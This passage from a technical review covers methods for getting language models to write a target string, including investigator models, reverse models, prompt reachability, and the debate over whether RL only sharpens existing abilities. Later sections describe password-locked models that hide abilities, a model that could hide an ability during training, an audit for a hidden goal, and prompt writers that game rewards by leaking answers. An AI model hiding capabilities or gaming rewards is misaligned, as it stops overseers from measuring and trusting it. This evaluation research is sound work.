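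Too many rounds of preference training can make the investigator worse. On a separate set of strings that chat models are supposed to avoid, the targets' log-probability rose over the first several rounds but could later fall sharply as the investigator began to write gibberish. Li and colleagues suspect that the investigator's prompts had lost most of their variety by then and so made poor training data. If the candidate prompts are nearly the same, a pair may differ only in a meaningless detail, yet DPO still treats one as better. Training with the strategy penalty was more stable, but it brought little improvement after about the fourth round.

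Other prompt writers can take the same shortcut. *GPS* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement to write a separate prompt for each question, and a frozen model then answers the question using that prompt. The prompt writer can earn the reward by solving the question itself and putting the answer in the prompt, so a third model checks for this. When the goal is a target string, a simple filter could reject prompts that share a long run of words with the target, but it would miss prompts that spell the string out letter by letter or encode it.

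### Reverse language models

Li and colleagues' method starts with supervised training of a type of reverse language model, which works back from a text to what came before it. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained one with 160 million parameters on text with the tokens reversed. It proposes openings that would naturally lead to a given string. Pfau and colleagues used it to guide a search for openings that made another small model likely to write toxic text. This search beat the leading gradient-based method, and its openings were more likely to work on a second model. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, released reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens.

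A general reverse model learns what usually comes before a string in ordinary text. Li and colleagues instead trained theirs on the frozen model's own continuations, so its guesses reflect how that particular model behaves. Both kinds of reverse model generalise from their training data, but a random string has no usual predecessor, so their proposals for it are likely to be poor.

Reverse models can also help make prompts readable. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that gibberish prompts appear because most searches maximise only $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the prompt, and ignore $\pi(x)$, the probability of the prompt itself. Gibberish token sequences far outnumber readable ones, and some of them happen to make the answer very likely.

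Their method samples from the distribution proportional to $\pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, which is also the target of Li and colleagues' objective when $\beta = 1$. It starts with a question from a reverse model, then repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes one or two tokens. It always accepts a change that raises the product of the two probabilities, after a correction for how likely the edit was, and accepts other changes only some of the time. By the end, it accepted about 2% of proposed changes. Li and colleagues' investigator takes longer to train but can then write a prompt for a new target immediately, whereas this search starts again for every target.

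A language model acting as judge preferred the sampled questions to those from three gradient-based searches for 329 of 371 question-answer pairs. The unrestricted gradient search made the answers more likely than the original questions did, but its prompts were unreadable. All three gradient searches produced more fluent prompts when they started from the reverse model's guess. Readable prompts didn't always produce the target answer, though. For the target "Sebastian Vettel", one sampled question about the world's racing drivers led the model to answer "Lewis Hamilton".

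### Which outputs a prompt can reach

A prompt of only a few tokens may be enough to make a model produce an unlikely output. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of them, so that greedy decoding would produce a chosen next token. They call a token reachable if such a prompt exists. For Falcon-7b, which has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the results depended heavily on which token was the target.

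| Target token | Share that the search reached |
|---|---|
| The true next token in the passage | 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from all likelihood ranks | 46% |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached, those ranked low at the start needed prompts about as long as those ranked high did. A low starting probability is therefore much less of an obstacle here than in reinforcement with an exact-match reward. The search used the model's gradients to find changes to the prompt that would raise the target's probability, so the target didn't have to appear in a sample first. The percentages are minimums, since a better search might have reached more tokens.

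Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. At each position, the fixed passage pushes the layer's output in some direction. Part of that push points away from the desired output, and the prompt has to cancel it. The output is unreachable with $k$ prompt tokens if, at any position,

$$\|Y_{\perp}\| > k\gamma$$

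where $\|Y_{\perp}\|$ is the size of the unwanted part, measured with the passage alone, and $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest possible token vector. A prompt twice as long can cancel up to twice as much. The theorem doesn't cover a complete model with many layers, so it can't show which strings are out of reach for a chatbot.

The experiments covered only single tokens. Longer strings are harder to reach because they far outnumber short prompts, and each prompt has exactly one output under greedy decoding. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of up to ten tokens and about $10^{77}$ strings of 16 tokens, so these prompts can reach at most about one such string in $8 \times 10^{28}$. The same limit applies to sampling if the string has to appear more than half the time, because a prompt can give at most one string a probability above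 50%.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and the count doesn't rule out a short prompt for a film quote, which the model may have memorised. But a prompt for a typical random string has to be about as long as the string. The obvious way to write one is to include the string and ask the model to repeat it, which may be the only practical strategy.

When a search finds nothing, sampling can still put a limit on how often a given set of prompts succeeds. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, calculate how many samples are needed to see every outcome that has a probability of at least $\rho$. For $N$ possible outcomes and a failure chance of $\delta$, the number is

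$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\rho)}\right)$$

A reply either matches the target string or doesn't, so $N = 2$. If about 3,700 prompts and replies include no match, the success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts drawn from the same distribution.

The same researchers found that prompts often fail to control even simple properties of text. They asked three small chat models for stories at a chosen level of formality and gave feedback over five turns. Without examples, none of the models could reach every level from at least 90% of the opening conversations. With five examples in the first request, two of them could. The stories often overshot the requested level even when the feedback stated both the requested and actual scores.

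### Rare behaviour and newer auditing methods

Auditors usually look for a type of behaviour that many different replies could show, so they can no longer calculate an exact log-probability. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes this problem at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that trains investigators by reinforcement. When the behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt earns a reward of zero. To solve this, Transluce samples replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the frozen model is to show the behaviour. Its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* calls this the propensity bound and lists Llama and Qwen among the models tested.

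The standard bound of this type shows why the reward becomes smoother. Let $S$ be the set of replies that count as a success, and let $g$ be a proposal model that writes only such replies. Then

$$\log \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[y \in S] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(y)\big]$$

Suppose 1,000 replies would succeed and the frozen model gives each a probability of one in a billion, for a total of one in a million. If $g$ produces all of them equally often, the bound is exactly one in a million. If it produces only one, the bound is one in a billion, which is still correct but much too low. In both cases, a slightly better prompt raises the bound, even if the behaviour has never appeared in a sample from the frozen model. For a single target string, $g$ can produce that string every time, and the bound becomes $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, the reward that Li and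 colleagues used.

In *RLPE* (2026), the policy is an advisor model that reads a batch of questions with the frozen model's replies and a score of 0 or 1 for each, then writes a new prompt to correct the mistakes. For a target string, failed replies could show whether the frozen model had refused, added an introduction or corrected a deliberate misspelling, which a score alone would not. This might help the advisor find a working prompt sooner, though its training would still need at least one success.

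Several attempts can also be better than one in a full audit, where an agent has to work out what is unusual about a model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools investigated a model that had been given a hidden goal. It found the goal in 13% of runs, and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so much of the benefit of further runs was lost, either because the agents made the same mistakes or because the combined system failed to select the right answer. The second problem doesn't arise with a target string, because a program can check every reply for an exact match.

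## What a successful or failed run shows about the model

After a successful run, the model writes the target string reliably. Training may have elicited an ability the model already had, or it may have installed a new one. If a run fails, the model may be unable to write the string, or it may only write it too rarely on that prompt for training to find it.

### Elicited and installed strings

Every string has some probability before training, so the difference between eliciting and installing is one of degree. One way to measure it is the amount of information that training adds. Taking a string from a starting probability of $p_0$ to near certainty adds

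$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p_0} \text{ bits,}$$

which is the KL divergence from the starting model with the logarithm in base 2. Qwen2-7B wrote the film quote 3.52% of the time before training, so learning to write it every time added about 4.8 bits, the same as picking one option out of 28. A one-in-a-million string takes 20 bits. The fox sentence takes 135 if the model starts by guessing uniformly.

Success with an exact-match reward is good evidence that training elicited a string the model could already produce. When GRPO trains on a single prompt, a group without a hit leaves the weights essentially unchanged, so the first hit comes from the starting model. The number of rollouts before that hit gives a rough estimate of the string's starting probability. This reasoning fails if a warm start, a partial-credit reward or training on other prompts has changed the weights before the first hit. For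 example, an edit-distance reward can teach the model the string a few characters at a time.

Prompt search avoids the problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, but if the prompt contains the string, success shows only that the model can copy it.

A model may also have learned a string that it almost never writes on the training prompt. Researchers can check for this with teacher forcing, by giving the starting model the first half of the string and calculating the probability of the rest. If "life is like a box of chocolates" makes the rest of the film quote likely, the model had already learned the quote, and training only changed when it writes it. The second half of a random string would be about as unlikely as it was without the first half.

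Another test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on other film quotes, leaving out the target, and measure how much the target's log-probability rises. A large rise could not come from copying the target. Clay and colleagues' SFT+ models can't be used for this test because their fine-tuning data always included the quote.

### Comparison runs

Comparing the target with a matched string shows whether training affected the target in particular. The matched string should have about as many tokens as the target and the same starting log-probability on the training prompt, preferably with the same mix of likely and unlikely tokens. The researcher rewards only the target but tracks both strings. If the target's log-probability rises by 10 and the other string's by 8, most of the rise is not specific to the target. The model may just have learned to write short sentences without capitals.

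A separate run can reward an invented sentence that starts out as unlikely as the film quote. If both take the same number of steps to learn, the quote's fame gave it no advantage beyond its starting probability. Both runs need several repetitions because the number of steps before the model first produces the rewarded string varies so much.

A random-reward run shows how much the model changes when the reward carries no information. In the translation experiments by Choshen and colleagues, a constant reward raised the BLEU score as much as a real one did. For a rare string, though, rewards drawn at random are a poor control for an exact-match reward, because they give every GRPO group full-sized advantages, while an exact-match reward gives most groups none. Shuffling the real rewards among the rollouts in each group preserves the number and size of the rewards but breaks their link to the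 string. If $\log p$ rises as much with shuffled rewards as with real ones, the reward did not cause the rise.

Results on the training prompt can also differ from results on other prompts. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's answers to prompts from its reinforcement training resemble one another more than its answers to unseen prompts do. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) After a target-string run, useful test prompts include rewordings of the training prompt, requests for other quotes, and unrelated questions. If the string appears in answers to unrelated questions, training has changed much more of the model's behavior than intended.

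### Training on random rewards

Training can damage a model's other abilities even when the reward curve looks normal, so it is important to test those abilities too. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other model families did not improve consistently. Clay and colleagues suspected that the choice of training prompts also mattered, so they gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared a narrow set of prompts with a broad one.

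Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 mathematics prompts, as in the earlier work. After training on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

OLMo 3 did not improve in either case. Training on 100 mathematics prompts caused the steep fall in its GSM8K score described earlier, but its scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, each fell by only two or three points, and entropy fell slightly. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction following, all three scores collapsed and entropy rose sharply.

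Clay and colleagues explain the narrow results as sharpening, in which random rewards make the model's usual responses to those prompts even more common. This helps if those responses are mostly right. The explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3, which already answered 86% of the GSM8K questions correctly and should have gained from becoming more consistent. The two sets of prompts also differed in size and variety, so the experiment can't show whether size or variety protected the other abilities.

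A run with one prompt and one string is even narrower. If the same pattern holds, any damage will mostly affect similar prompts, and a general benchmark such as MMLU could miss it. Asking the model for other quotes or giving it other exact-copying tasks would be a more sensitive test. The damage may also be smaller than OLMo 3's, because an exact-match reward on a rare string produces far fewer updates than random rewards.

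The Qwen result shows that a higher score after training does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. This matters most for a string the model already writes often, such as the film quote that an SFT+ model writes 43% of the time, because sharpening alone could make it more common. Random rewards have no comparable way to make a one-in-a-million string more likely.

### Whether reinforcement only sharpens

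Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement can give a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. They drew $n$ samples for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated

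$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. Averaging it over a benchmark shows how many problems a model can solve with $k$ tries at each.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
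| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on the first try but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code generation and in problems that include images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the untrained model solved 23 when given many attempts. A version trained by reinforcement solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the untrained model's did not close the gap.

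By contrast, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model did better than its starting model at every value of $k$ tested.

Pass@k can fall only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 49.5%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. This trade-off can't occur with one prompt and one target string, because any rise in the string's probability raises pass@k for every $k$.

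The choice of $k$ also determines what counts as new. A one-in-a-million string has a pass@256 of 0.026%, so a run that raised its probability to 50% would look like a new ability at $k = 256$. At $k = 10$ million, pass@k was already above 99.99% before training, so the same run would look like sharpening. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they defend their values of $k$ as practical numbers of attempts.

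### Replies about lucky answers and combined skills

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a second language model judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement scored higher than its starting model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every $k$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which included many physics problems.

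Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of their untrained model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain only part of the crossover. The objection doesn't apply to an exact string, since there is no reasoning to check.

Other researchers looked for new combinations of familiar skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a total. The models then solved games with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement can build new abilities from smaller tasks a model can already do. But in *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematical skills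 separately and in combination, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked which problems a model became able or unable to solve during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

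On three benchmarks kept out of training, the starting model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. Some of these successes could be luck, so the researchers calculated how likely luck was. If the model's chance of solving a problem has not changed, each success is equally likely to fall in the earlier or later set of 256 attempts. The chance that all $c$ successes fall in the later set is

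$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

or 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 70 problems had five or more successes.

At the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the starting model had not solved, but failed 152 of the 711 that it had. The starting model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain the net loss. The gains are less certain, because the trained model solved most of those problems only once or twice.

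In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts. Every one of these rollouts had a reward of −1, so the updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the two harder benchmarks. This shows that reinforcement need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because the starting model could already solve many of those problems with more attempts. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts still fails eight out of eight attempts 93% of the time.

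In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses to prompts sharing a model's weights. A problem with a 1% success rate produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight attempts. Those groups give GRPO no learning signal, but updates from easier problems keep changing the weights and can make the correct answer even rarer before the model samples it. Zhou applied the ordinary update only to problems that the starting model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and used a KL penalty on the others to keep the model close to its starting distribution. Across three runs, this improved both pass@1 and success with many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO.

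Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They first trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on mostly rare classes at first raised the number of images the network could classify within several attempts, but later lowered it as the network forgot the common classes. They argue that language models behave the same way. Training on hard problems can extend what a model solves, and the gain shows up on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting hides it in mathematics.

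They also found that a linear approximation around the starting weights often predicts a trained language model's behaviour well, which suggests that reinforcement changes the model's internal features very little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

The evidence suggests that exact rewards mainly sharpen what the model can already do, with modest gains beyond that. The pass@k comparisons mostly used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger training runs. The question is easier to answer for a single string, because an exact-match reward can only strengthen what the model has already sampled. Partial credit could in principle teach the model a new string, but it did not in the film-quote experiment.

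### What a failed run rules out

An exact-match GRPO run that never hits the target is effectively a large sampling test of the starting model. If 102,400 rollouts contain no hit, the starting model's probability of producing the target on that prompt is below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. The model may still have learned the string, and another prompt might produce it.

If the run also trained on other prompts or used partial credit, the final model is a poor guide to the original one. Training may have made the string rarer, as it did with many of the mathematics problems in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Teacher forcing should therefore be run on the starting weights as well as the final ones.

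A model can also have an ability that it doesn't show on ordinary prompts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes building such a model with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt begins and ends with a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about a car being in the shop, so that the model could not treat every odd sentence as the password.

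Suppose a password-locked model imitates a weak model perfectly when the password is absent, and the weak model never solves a certain problem. Reinforcement on prompts without the password would then find no successes, just as it would with a model that never had the ability, and only adding the password would distinguish the two. A model could also hide an ability by avoiding the rewarded behaviour during training.

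Training against a string does not necessarily erase it. In one experiment, Pythia-160M, a small open model, was trained on 2,560 passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. Preference training penalised the model for writing any of them after one prefix. Fine-tuning then taught it to write 95% of them after a different prefix. The other 5% appeared only in penalised examples, yet at the best point in training, the model gave their tokens probabilities averaging 13% higher than chance after the second prefix.

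The 13% applies to each token, so a whole password became about seven times as likely as a random guess, though still extremely unlikely. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs, but only in some models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were left out of the second stage and half of the network stayed frozen. The result still shows that a model can retain information about text it has only ever learned to avoid. The SFT− models, which never wrote the film quote in 10,000 samples, may therefore still contain information about it.
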